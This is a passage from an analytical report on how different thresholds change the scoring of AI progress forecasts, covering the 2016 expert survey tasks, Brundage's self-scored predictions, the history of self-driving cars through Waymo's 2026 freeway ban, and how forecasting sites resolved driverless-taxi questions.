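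At that rate, whether the experts look skilled can depend on a few disputed verdicts. Levermore's own interval for the number of tasks met was 7 to 15. If the true number was 7, and the three he wrongly accepted all had 10% forecasts, the score would be about 0.14. If the true number was 15, and the five he wrongly rejected all had 10% forecasts, the score would be about 0.34. Just two wrongly rejected tasks with 10% forecasts would raise the score to 0.26, worse than answering 50% every time. One reader initially thought that ChatGPT had already met two such tasks, translating as well as an untrained bilingual person and writing a good high-school essay.

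However, some of the hardest questions about feasibility don't affect the score. Another reader asked how many more tasks AI systems would have completed if leading laboratories had tried. Levermore's rough guess was a 40–50% chance that they would have managed two out of four: Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and mastering Go from no more games than top players have played. The first three all had 50% forecasts, so the experts' score would be the same whether or not a laboratory could have done them. Only success at Go, which had a 10% forecast, would change the score.

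### Three tasks under three thresholds

For the two revised tasks and the high-school essay, the answer can depend on the evidence a scorer requires. The essay had to earn high grades in a history class and pass plagiarism detectors. The table gives the verdicts for early 2023 that the evidence cited by Levermore and his readers would support. None of the three tasks had an agreed benchmark, so the middle column uses the closest available substitute.

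| Task | Selected demonstration | Ranking or marked test | Reliable success as described | Levermore's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | Met: AlphaStar beat a professional | Depends on the pass mark: above 99.8% of players, below the champions | Not shown | Not met |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | Met, if a university paper counts: a professor called one written with ChatGPT the best in the class | Not met: teachers gave middling or low marks | Not shown | Not met |
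| Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well | Met: ChatGPT gave convincing explanations in a few trials | No test available | Not shown: one chess game broke down | Met |

If a selected demonstration is enough, all three tasks were met and the experts' score is 0.24. The score is 0.19 if the system has to succeed reliably under the conditions described, because none of the three was shown to meet that standard. Levermore applied neither threshold consistently. He accepted a few informal trials as proof that ChatGPT could explain games, but rejected similar anecdotes about essays and held StarCraft to the strictest reading of "best".

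His decision on the essay was reasonable given what he had seen. One teacher had marked two ChatGPT history essays at 9 out of 20 or lower. Another gave 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade, to a ChatGPT essay on the survey's own example question, about whaling and the industrial revolution. Levermore suspected that the student had done some of the writing in the university paper, so we can't tell from the anecdote how much human help the system had, which a strict scorer would want to know.

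The essay milestone also shows how replacing "feasible" with "publicly achieved" can change a verdict. Soon after the post appeared, a reader argued that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could write essays that met the standard. Levermore agreed but left his verdict unchanged, because he didn't regard the system as released by his February cut-off. He conceded that counting it would also be reasonable, since OpenAI had evidently built the underlying model before then. Under the survey's definition, the essay forecast should then have counted as met, because a laboratory that already has such a system can certainly build one within a year. That would raise the experts' score to 0.24.

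StarCraft is a less certain case of the same problem. The task required a program to play from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar did not do. Its developers had also limited how many actions per minute it could take, so that it couldn't win on speed alone. One reader argued that without this limit it would probably have beaten the champions, and that a laboratory could have trained another program to read the screen. If so, the task was feasible although nobody had done it. This is plausible, but a scorer who accepted it would be judging a forecast by an experiment that nobody ran.

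Some disagreements had nothing to do with how well a system performed. One of the survey's tasks was to write clean Python code for a simple method such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, when "given only" a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A researcher at AI Impacts objected that language models don't qualify, because their training data already include quicksort programs. Levermore thought "given" referred to what the system receives when it does the task, not what it learned from beforehand. He compared it with the StarCraft task, in which a system could presumably train on more than a video of the screen. Both readings are defensible, and more testing would not decide between them. The stricter one would change a "yes" on a 10% forecast to a "no" and lower the experts' score to 0.19.

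### When the forecaster is also the judge

Ambiguities like these can arise even when the same person writes and scores the questions. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had similar trouble scoring forecasts he had written only a year earlier.

At the start of 2017, Brundage gave a 60% chance to "StarCraft progress via deep learning" (the use of many-layered neural networks). He added that he expected one of the top three programs in that year's StarCraft competition for AI systems to use deep learning. The best-placed program that did so came fourth, and Brundage marked the forecast false in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). He noted, however, that researchers had used deep learning to make progress on parts of the game that year, so the forecast was arguably true if the competition was just one possible sign of progress. His wording had left this open, and he chose the stricter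 reading to avoid favouring himself.

He had also given a 70% chance that an AI system would score more than 120% at Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, on a scale where a professional game tester scores 100%. He did not specify whether he meant the system's best run or its average. He later noticed that a system had exceeded 120% in a single run in 2016, before he made the forecast, but that the result did not reproduce in other runs. Since researchers usually report averages, he marked this forecast false as well.

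Brundage scored 0.22 over 12 forecasts. By the formula above, accepting the looser reading of the StarCraft forecast would improve this to 0.21, and also accepting the single run at Montezuma's Revenge would bring it to 0.17. He helped his score by marking three forecasts about average Atari scores as true, although the systems that met them used more computation or more practice data than earlier ones. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist whom he consulted, thought that none of the three would have come true at equal computation. Marking them false would have worsened Brundage's score to 0.31. So even a careful forecaster who knew exactly what he had meant could have reported anything from a good score to a poor one.

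### Later surveys and what can be scored now

Researchers have repeated the survey several times, sometimes with different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a follow-up that went back to some of the 2016 respondents. It again included tasks such as writing a bestselling novel, but defined "human-level machine intelligence" as machines collectively being able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks. This is an easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so the two surveys could produce different dates even if nobody had changed their mind about the pace of progress.

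AI Impacts asked about several of the 2016 tasks again in its 2022 survey. By Levermore's rough reading of the data, the median forecast for an AI system composing a Top 40 song fell from ten years to about five, and for answering open-ended factual questions it fell from ten years to about three. He had judged the second task already met. He also found that respondents still expected to wait for many of the tasks he considered done before the survey went out. He took this as a sign that the experts were poorly informed about recent progress. But they may also have been applying a stricter threshold than he was, in which case they were forecasting a different event from the one he judged to have happened.

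AI Impacts published its most recent survey round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covers 1,580 respondents and defines HLMI much as the 2016 survey did. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

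The difference between feasibility and adoption can't explain that 56-year gap, at least as the questions were originally written. In 2016 the occupations question was also about what machines "could be built" to do. A machine that can do every task can do the tasks in every occupation, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. But respondents put HLMI 45 years away and full automation 122 years away. It is unclear why, but people may find it hard to ignore adoption when they imagine whole jobs disappearing. If so, respondents may not forecast feasibility even when they are told to think about it.

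Nobody seems to have published a full rescoring of the 32 tasks since Levermore's. One would be more informative now, because half of the original survey asked for the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. A scorer could use these probabilities without rounding. The median answers add up to about 13 expected successes out of 32, and include a 70% chance for StarCraft, 25% for the high-school essay and 1% for a bestselling novel or short story. Allowing laboratories a further year to implement whatever was feasible, as Levermore did, would move the cut-off to mid-2027.

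The scorer would still have to decide what to do about tasks that nobody attempted. The ten-year forecast for Angry Birds was 90%, so it would add 0.01 to the sum of squared errors if the task was feasible and 0.81 if it was not. If no laboratory ever seriously attempts the game, the scorer will have to either guess whether an attempt would have succeeded or leave the task out.

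## Self-driving cars and the dates at which each threshold was met

Universities and companies have been making public attempts at self-driving cars for more than 30 years, so nobody has to guess whether a serious attempt would have succeeded. Depending on the threshold, "AI can drive a car" became true in 1995, 2005, 2007 or 2020, or was still false in December 2026.

### Levels of automation and operating areas

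SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. The levels describe how the car and the person divide the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, explains the higher ones in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026):

- *Level 2:* The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at all times. Many new cars offer this.
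- *Level 3:* The car drives without constant supervision in specified conditions, but a person must sit in the driver's seat and take over when the car asks. Such cars are very rare.
- *Level 4:* The car does all the driving under certain conditions, with no human supervision. Waymo's driverless taxis are at this level.
- *Level 5:* The car drives itself under all conditions. No such car exists yet.

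When a Level 3 car can't continue driving itself, it can hand control to the person in the driver's seat, but a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a reasonably safe stop, usually by pulling over, because there may be nobody in that seat.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive, which can specify streets, speeds, weather and hours of the day. A shuttle on one private road and a taxi service covering all of San Francisco can both be Level 4, so we can't tell from the level alone how much of ordinary driving a car can do. We also can't tell how well it drives, because a Level 4 car that crashed every week would still be classed as Level 4.

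Level 2 driving is supervised use, and a Level 4 taxi service is limited unsupervised service. Level 3 falls between them because nobody has to watch the road, but somebody must be ready to take over. General reliable use would require a dependable car that was either Level 5 or Level 4 with very few restrictions.

### Demonstrations and competitions, 1995 to 2007

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. A camera behind the windscreen filmed the road. The software used features running parallel to the road, such as lane markings and the edges of the tarmac, to estimate how the road curved and where the van was in its lane, and steered accordingly.

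The computer steered the van for 98.2% of the distance across the country. The researchers steered the remaining 52 miles and worked the accelerator and brake for the whole trip. The 98.2% therefore covers only steering, and the van could not have stopped for a red light on its own. The demonstration was still remarkable, and the researchers were unusually honest in publishing the share that the computer had not steered.

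DARPA, the US military's research agency, then set a harder test. Vehicles in its Grand Challenge had to cross the Mojave Desert with nobody inside, following a route that the organisers supplied about two hours before the start. In March 2004, 15 vehicles attempted a course of about 142 miles for a $1 million prize. None finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

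The desert course had no traffic. DARPA held the Urban Challenge in November 2007 on the streets of a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law and deal with each other and with human-driven cars. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course of about 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon's entry, Boss, came first.

The DARPA challenges produced benchmark results, since every team faced the same course and rules. DARPA also announced the attempts in advance, and the public saw the failures. But each vehicle made only one run, and the Urban Challenge was easier than driving in a real city because it had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Officials also followed each vehicle with a radio control that could stop it. Someone who predicted in 2003 that a car would soon drive itself through traffic was right by the benchmark threshold in 2007, 13 years before members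 of the public could hail a driverless car.

### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car leaving a house, driving through California streets and parking itself at the company's offices. Tesla claimed in the opening caption that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself.

In a July 2022 deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made the film. The deposition was part of a lawsuit over a driver's death, and Reuters reported it in January 2023. He said Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, which it did not do for its customers' cars, and that drivers had taken control during the test runs. A test car hit a fence in the company's car park while the team was trying to film the car parking with nobody inside. He said the film was meant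 to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could buy in 2016.

Elluswamy's explanation comes close to defending the film as a demonstration of feasibility, and the film does prove that the car could complete that route at least once. But viewers had no way of knowing about the map, the interventions, the fence or how many runs the team had made.

An update in October 2015 let Tesla's cars steer themselves on motorways while the driver watched. Tesla sold a more ambitious version as Full Self-Driving, and in November 2022 it opened a test release for city streets to everyone in North America who had bought it. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of the industry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, Full Self-Driving still requires constant human supervision.

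### Taking the person out of the driver's seat

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and later made it a separate company, Waymo. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of the project's small prototypes, which had no steering wheel or pedals. This was the company's first ride on public roads with nobody able to take over from inside the car. The company selected the ride as a demonstration and made it public more than a year later.

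Waymo began regular testing with an empty driver's seat in October 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, at first with an employee in the back. When it launched its commercial taxi service in the Phoenix area in December 2018, it put a trained driver back behind the wheel. The service was therefore still supervised use, although a headline calling it a "self-driving taxi service" would have been accurate. Over the next two years, a small group of customers took some rides without a driver, under confidentiality agreements.

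On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in about 50 square miles of Phoenix's suburbs. This is the best date for limited unsupervised service, because anyone with the app could take a ride and talk about it afterwards, and no employee in the car was checking the driving. The earlier dates are defensible only if the threshold doesn't require public access.

By this measure, Waymo's unsupervised driving in one suburb came two years before Tesla let every North American buyer try supervised driving on city streets. Waymo simplified the problem by choosing where its cars would go and Tesla by leaving a person in charge, so neither had to solve the other's problem first.

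### Where driverless cars run now

Waymo's service has grown quickly since 2023. By March 2026 it was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024. It operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Much of the activity is in California, where Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the company's state filings to count 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week.

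Waymo's service may not be cheap to run. Hubbard found that 47.9% of its miles in California between July and September carried no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Some of those cars were on their way to a customer or a depot, but many had no ride assigned. Possible reasons include a fleet that has outgrown demand and preparation for new areas, but the filings don't show which apply.

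#### Freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides in California in November 2025, more than five years after its public launch in Phoenix. It paused them in May 2026 because its cars were failing to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the same fault, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. Freeway rides returned at the end of July, but a year after the California opening, Waymo was no longer offering them anywhere.

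The fix failed on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

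The order applies only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company had offered them in only five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas, while other reports give 15. Service on ordinary streets continues, but on freeways Waymo has gone back from unsupervised service to tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

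#### Snow, floods and school buses

Waymo says the cities where it operates get no appreciable snowfall, so its service record contains almost no evidence about snow. In May 2026 the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also mentions a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles over software that had led some into standing water. An earlier recall, in December 2025, followed several cases of cars passing school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out.

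An attentive human driver would rarely make these mistakes. Waymo's cars also make them rarely relative to the millions of miles they drive each week, but a recall affects the whole fleet because every car runs much the same software. General reliable use requires a system to handle snow, floods and roadworks routinely, and Waymo's cars don't yet do that.

#### Other operators

Waymo once had a large American rival in Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, regulators gave both companies full approval for driverless taxi services in San Francisco. Less than two months later, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Level 4 cars normally pull over when something goes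 wrong, but here doing so added to her injuries.

California suspended Cruise's permits that October, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. Shepardson of Reuters reported that it later agreed to pay a $112,500 penalty for failing to give regulators prompt and complete information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Cruise had met the threshold for limited unsupervised service but later stopped meeting it, so recording only the date it first did so would overstate what it achieved.

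Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the first rides there without such an employee. Tesla has since launched the Cybercab, which it designed as a driverless taxi, in the same city. The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation the day after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tesla has therefore begun a limited unsupervised service, but nobody outside the company can work out how often its taxis crash because, according to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

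In August 2022, the Chinese internet company Baidu began charging for rides with no one in the car but the passengers, through its Apollo Go service in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. In October 2025, it reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, similar to Waymo's weekly number that spring.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

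| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected from the benchmark, and three serious ones, compared with 58. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

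#### Building the human benchmark

Waymo can't simply divide the number of human crashes by the number of miles people drive, because its cars use different roads and report far more of their crashes. It builds the benchmark as follows:

1. It takes police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways.
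2. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so a plain city average would be too low.
3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, people never report to the police.
4. It counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, whoever was at fault.

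The third step has the most obvious effect on the injury figure. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would still be large, at 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82%, so the result doesn't depend on the federal estimate.

Empty cars may also bias the comparison, though Waymo is probably right that they can't explain most of the gap. A taxi with nobody in it has fewer people to injure, and nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. But airbags inflate with or without a passenger, and most of the people a car might hurt are outside it.

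The benchmark is an average of all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating it shows that replacing average drivers would reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The mileage combines every version of the software since the driverless service began.

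The record doesn't establish a lower death rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, which fits Kalra and Paddock's estimate that even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles. The data also leave out freeways, where the November incidents happened. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data for covering only urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

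#### Outside checks

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The most recent covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than for human drivers. Waymo chose the method, though peer reviewers could check it. The company also publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation.

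IIHS did a more independent check in July 2026. Its researchers used the crash reports that all driverless-car companies sent to the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, which left 736, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about a fifth of these to the police. Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of those police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles.

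| City | Police-reportable crashes per mile, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

The Austin result comes from a relatively small sample and is little cause for concern. For San Francisco, Waymo's analysis gives a 90% reduction, but that figure is for injury crashes, covers more recent miles and uses a benchmark weighted towards the busiest districts. The two San Francisco results don't contradict each other, but a headline writer could use either to describe the same cars in the same city. Across all four cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

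IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash reports, so its check is not completely independent. The check still makes it unlikely that the main result comes from how Waymo built its benchmark. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on city streets in warm places. IIHS's president similarly said that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

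### What people still do

A driverless car can request advice from a person elsewhere, for instance when it can't determine whether a lane is blocked. This is called remote assistance. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about it in February 2026, and all seven refused to say how often their staff intervene.

Waymo argues in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants answer specific questions sent by the cars, which can reject the answers. The assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once.

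That ratio rules out the suspicion that people are driving the cars remotely. Human Progress, an American website, contrasts it with the ratio in China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. Waymo would have needed 1,000 remote operators under that rule.

The companies wouldn't disclose how often their cars need remote assistance, but filings in California give some indication. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars there stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September 2026, about once every 200 miles or four times per 100 rides. If the whole fleet stopped at that rate, each of the 70 assistants on duty in February would have handled fewer than two stops an hour.

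The true number of requests is probably higher. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report "stoppage events", which are stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help. If Hubbard's figure counts these events, it leaves out every question an assistant answered within two minutes. It may also include stops in which the car would have moved off without help, since Waymo says it can't always tell whether the help was necessary.

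Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey uses this case to challenge the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also objects that half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and don't need a US driving licence. Tesla's remote staff can go beyond giving advice and drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

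#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it's safe to go. In normal conditions the assistant answers quickly.

Waymo's cars handled the San Francisco power outage for several hours. iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, a repost of a Reuters analysis, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals over the day. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars began to arrive faster than the assistants could answer them. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

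Waymo (2026) later told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these were at dark signals. The car eventually continued by itself in over 96% of cases, and staff or emergency workers had to move it in the others. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

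Waymo's distinction between advice and control fairly describes who was driving, but the power cut showed that the service could depend on people who weren't driving. A few dozen assistants are enough when cars run into trouble one at a time, but a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help with the same problem at once. An average rate of assistance would not reveal this weakness, even if every company published it.

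Remote assistance doesn't disqualify Waymo from limited unsupervised service, because nobody checks each journey and most miles involve no request for help. It would count against a stricter milestone such as "drives with no human help". A forecaster who means the stricter milestone should state it explicitly and specify whether a two-second confirmation from an assistant counts as help.

### The dates side by side

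The table gives the clearest early case for each threshold, with separate rows where the date depends on the type of road or on whether anyone sat in the driver's seat.

| Threshold | Event | Date | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected demonstration: steering | Carnegie Mellon's van crosses the United States | July 1995 | Worked the pedals throughout and steered for 52 miles |
| Selected demonstration: empty driver's seat | A blind passenger rides alone in Google's prototype in Austin | October 2015 | Chose the occasion and prepared the car |
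| Benchmark result: desert | Five vehicles finish DARPA's 132-mile course | October 2005 | Supplied the route and could stop the vehicles by radio |
| Benchmark result: traffic | Six vehicles finish DARPA's Urban Challenge | November 2007 | Kept pedestrians off the course and could stop the vehicles by radio |
| Supervised use: motorways | Tesla releases automatic steering to customers | October 2015 | Watched the road and took over when necessary |
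| Supervised use: city streets | Tesla opens its test release to all North American buyers | November 2022 | Watched the road and took over when necessary |
| Limited unsupervised service: city streets | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix | October 2020 | Answered the cars' requests for advice and retrieved stranded cars |
| Limited unsupervised service: freeways | Waymo opens freeway rides in California | November 2025; suspended November 2026 | Answered the cars' requests for advice and retrieved stranded cars |
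| General reliable use | None | Not met by December 2026 | Most of the world's driving |

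## Self-driving forecasts judged by different thresholds

On 13 March 2018, a forecasting site ruled that Waymo had launched a driverless service open to the public. Only a small group of testers chosen by Waymo could take a driverless ride then, and everyone else in Phoenix had to wait until October 2020. The site followed its own written rules, and other sites and forecasters with different rules have reached different conclusions about the same cars.

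### A public service for invited passengers

The ruling settled *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service open to the public* (2017), a question on Good Judgment Open (GJ Open). The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, posed it on 17 November 2017. The text below the title set two generous rules. A service would count even if only members of Waymo's early rider programme could use it. A safety operator could also be in the car, but not in the driver's seat.

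The early rider programme had started in April 2017, when Waymo began letting selected volunteers around Phoenix hail its minivans with an app. In November, Fortune (2017) reported that these riders had always had a human test driver in the vehicle. Because the rules named this existing programme, a forecaster could have wondered whether the answer was already "yes". On 4 December, GJ Open clarified that the programme "in its current capacity" was not a driverless service open to the public.

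The clarification didn't fully explain why the programme did not count. GJ Open could have meant that the programme was too exclusive, or that it would count once the test drivers left the driver's seat. The second reading fits the original rules better, since they accepted early riders as members of the public.

Korosec (2018) reported in *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now* that by March Waymo had begun carrying early riders with no test driver behind the wheel, though the driverless programme was still small. A Waymo employee and a camera operator rode with the passengers, according to GearBrain's *The first riders of Waymo's driverless taxis are already falling asleep*. GJ Open closed the question as "yes" on the day of Korosec's report.

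That verdict was correct under the written rules, but it's hard to defend from the title alone. Nine months later, Waymo offered its commercial service first to hundreds of existing early riders, and the cars still had supervising drivers (Waymo, 2018). In 2020, before the public opening that October, only 5–10% of its rides were fully driverless, according to Waymo (2020).

The 370 participants' final forecast was 15%. The table gives the squared error for that forecast and for the crowd's early forecast of about 75%.

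| Verdict | Final forecast of 15% | Early forecast of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72 | (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06 |
| No | (0.15 − 0)² = 0.02 | (0.75 − 0)² = 0.56 |

The crowd's forecast moved toward "no" over time, so resolving the question as "yes" makes its early forecast good and its final one badly wrong, while resolving it as "no" means the crowd corrected an early mistake and finished with an excellent forecast.

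According to the organisers' report, *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, the forecast began to drop on 28 November, reached about 40% in early December and recovered to about 50% by the end of the year. It then dropped sharply from 4 January and settled at 15%. The clarification can't explain the whole decline, because the decline began six days before it and partly reversed afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the low forecast to doubts about the technology, legal liability and consumer trust.

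The organisers also report that almost everyone who forecast in 2018 was more than 80% confident in either "yes" or "no". We would expect this split if people agreed about Waymo's plans but disagreed about what would count. Disagreement about Waymo itself could also explain it, and the organisers offer no evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

This was one of only two of the tournament's 17 questions on which the crowd still favored the wrong answer when the question was resolved. Wording also mattered in the other, which asked how many Model 3 cars Tesla would deliver. Forecasters relied on a website that estimated how many Tesla had produced.

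#### The same rules applied to Tesla

The rules about invited passengers and safety operators came up again when Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025. *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) was a question on Manifold, a site where people trade on the answers to questions, mostly with play money. The question's creator decided that a service for hand-picked guests would not count as a public launch but that one used by as few as ten members of the public whom Tesla hadn't picked could, and Tesla's service met this standard.

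The creator hadn't anticipated the employee in the front passenger seat when he wrote the question. He tentatively ruled that the cars would not be Level 4 if the employee had to watch the road the whole time with a finger on an emergency stop. He later distinguished a button that brakes immediately, which is supervision, from one that tells the car to stop when it's safe, which leaves the car in control. In early 2026, traders put the chance of a "yes" for Tesla at 9%.

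A service like Tesla's would have counted from its first day under GJ Open's 2017 rules, since the employee wasn't in the driver's seat. Waymo's rides of March 2018 would not have counted under the Manifold rules because Waymo had chosen the passengers.

### Similar questions on Metaculus

Metaculus asked almost the same question as GJ Open, with a deadline six months later, and the question resolved "no". In *Will a Self-Driving Car be available for ride service by the end* (2016), 336 people gave a 66% chance that a self-driving ride service would be available by the end of 2018. The "no" makes sense if the service had to be both driverless and available to ordinary customers, because in December 2018 Waymo's commercial service had drivers and its driverless rides were only for invited passengers.

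Both crowds would have scored much better if the two sites had swapped verdicts. The squared error of Metaculus's 66% forecast was 0.44, but it would have been 0.12 under GJ Open's verdict. The final error of GJ Open's crowd would have been 0.02 under Metaculus's verdict.

*Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), an older Metaculus question with an earlier deadline, opened on the last day of 2015. Its 198 forecasters gave a 35% chance. Metaculus resolved it as "no" on 9 January 2018, so "by 2018" meant by the start of that year. This is consistent with GJ Open's verdict, because Waymo's early riders still had test drivers at the start of January, and the question would also have resolved as "no" under GJ Open's generous rules. With a deadline at the end of 2018, it would have resolved as "yes" under the same rules.

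The phrase "fully autonomous" leaves more room for disagreement than the date. In an interview that Fortune (2015) published ten days before the question opened, Elon Musk defined it as Level 4 autonomy with a lower probability of an accident than a human driver. This is stricter than the SAE definition, which sets no minimum safety record. Google's prototype had already carried a blind passenger alone through Austin in October 2015, so someone who accepted a selected demonstration should have answered 100%. The 35% forecast has a squared error of 0.12 if the answer is "no" and 0.42 if it is "yes".

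Good Judgment Open's *Before 2017, will Google announce that it will conduct public testing* (2016) avoided some of this uncertainty by defining public testing as testing that allows members of the general public to use Google's cars. The answer was "no", although the Austin ride had taken place a year before the deadline. Such a definition makes it easier to see that one trip with one passenger isn't a testing programme.

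Naming a specific journey can help even more. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022) asked about a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco during rush hour. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved as "no". California had approved driverless taxi services in San Francisco in August 2023, so a question about the city alone could have had a different answer. The wording still leaves small gaps, such as whether a long waiting list would matter, but trying to book the trip would have mostly settled the question.

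### Level 4, level 5 and a bet about 2030

Forecasters can also take a threshold from an engineering standard. Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed and commercially* asked when cars at SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5 would become commercially available. The Level 4 question resolved to 20 October 2020, twelve days after Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public. The question for Level 3, a lower level of automation, resolved to a date six months later, in April 2021.

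"Commercially available" also needs interpretation. In October 2020 a customer could buy a ride in a Level 4 car but not the car itself. A forecaster who expected to see the cars in showrooms would have been surprised by the verdict.

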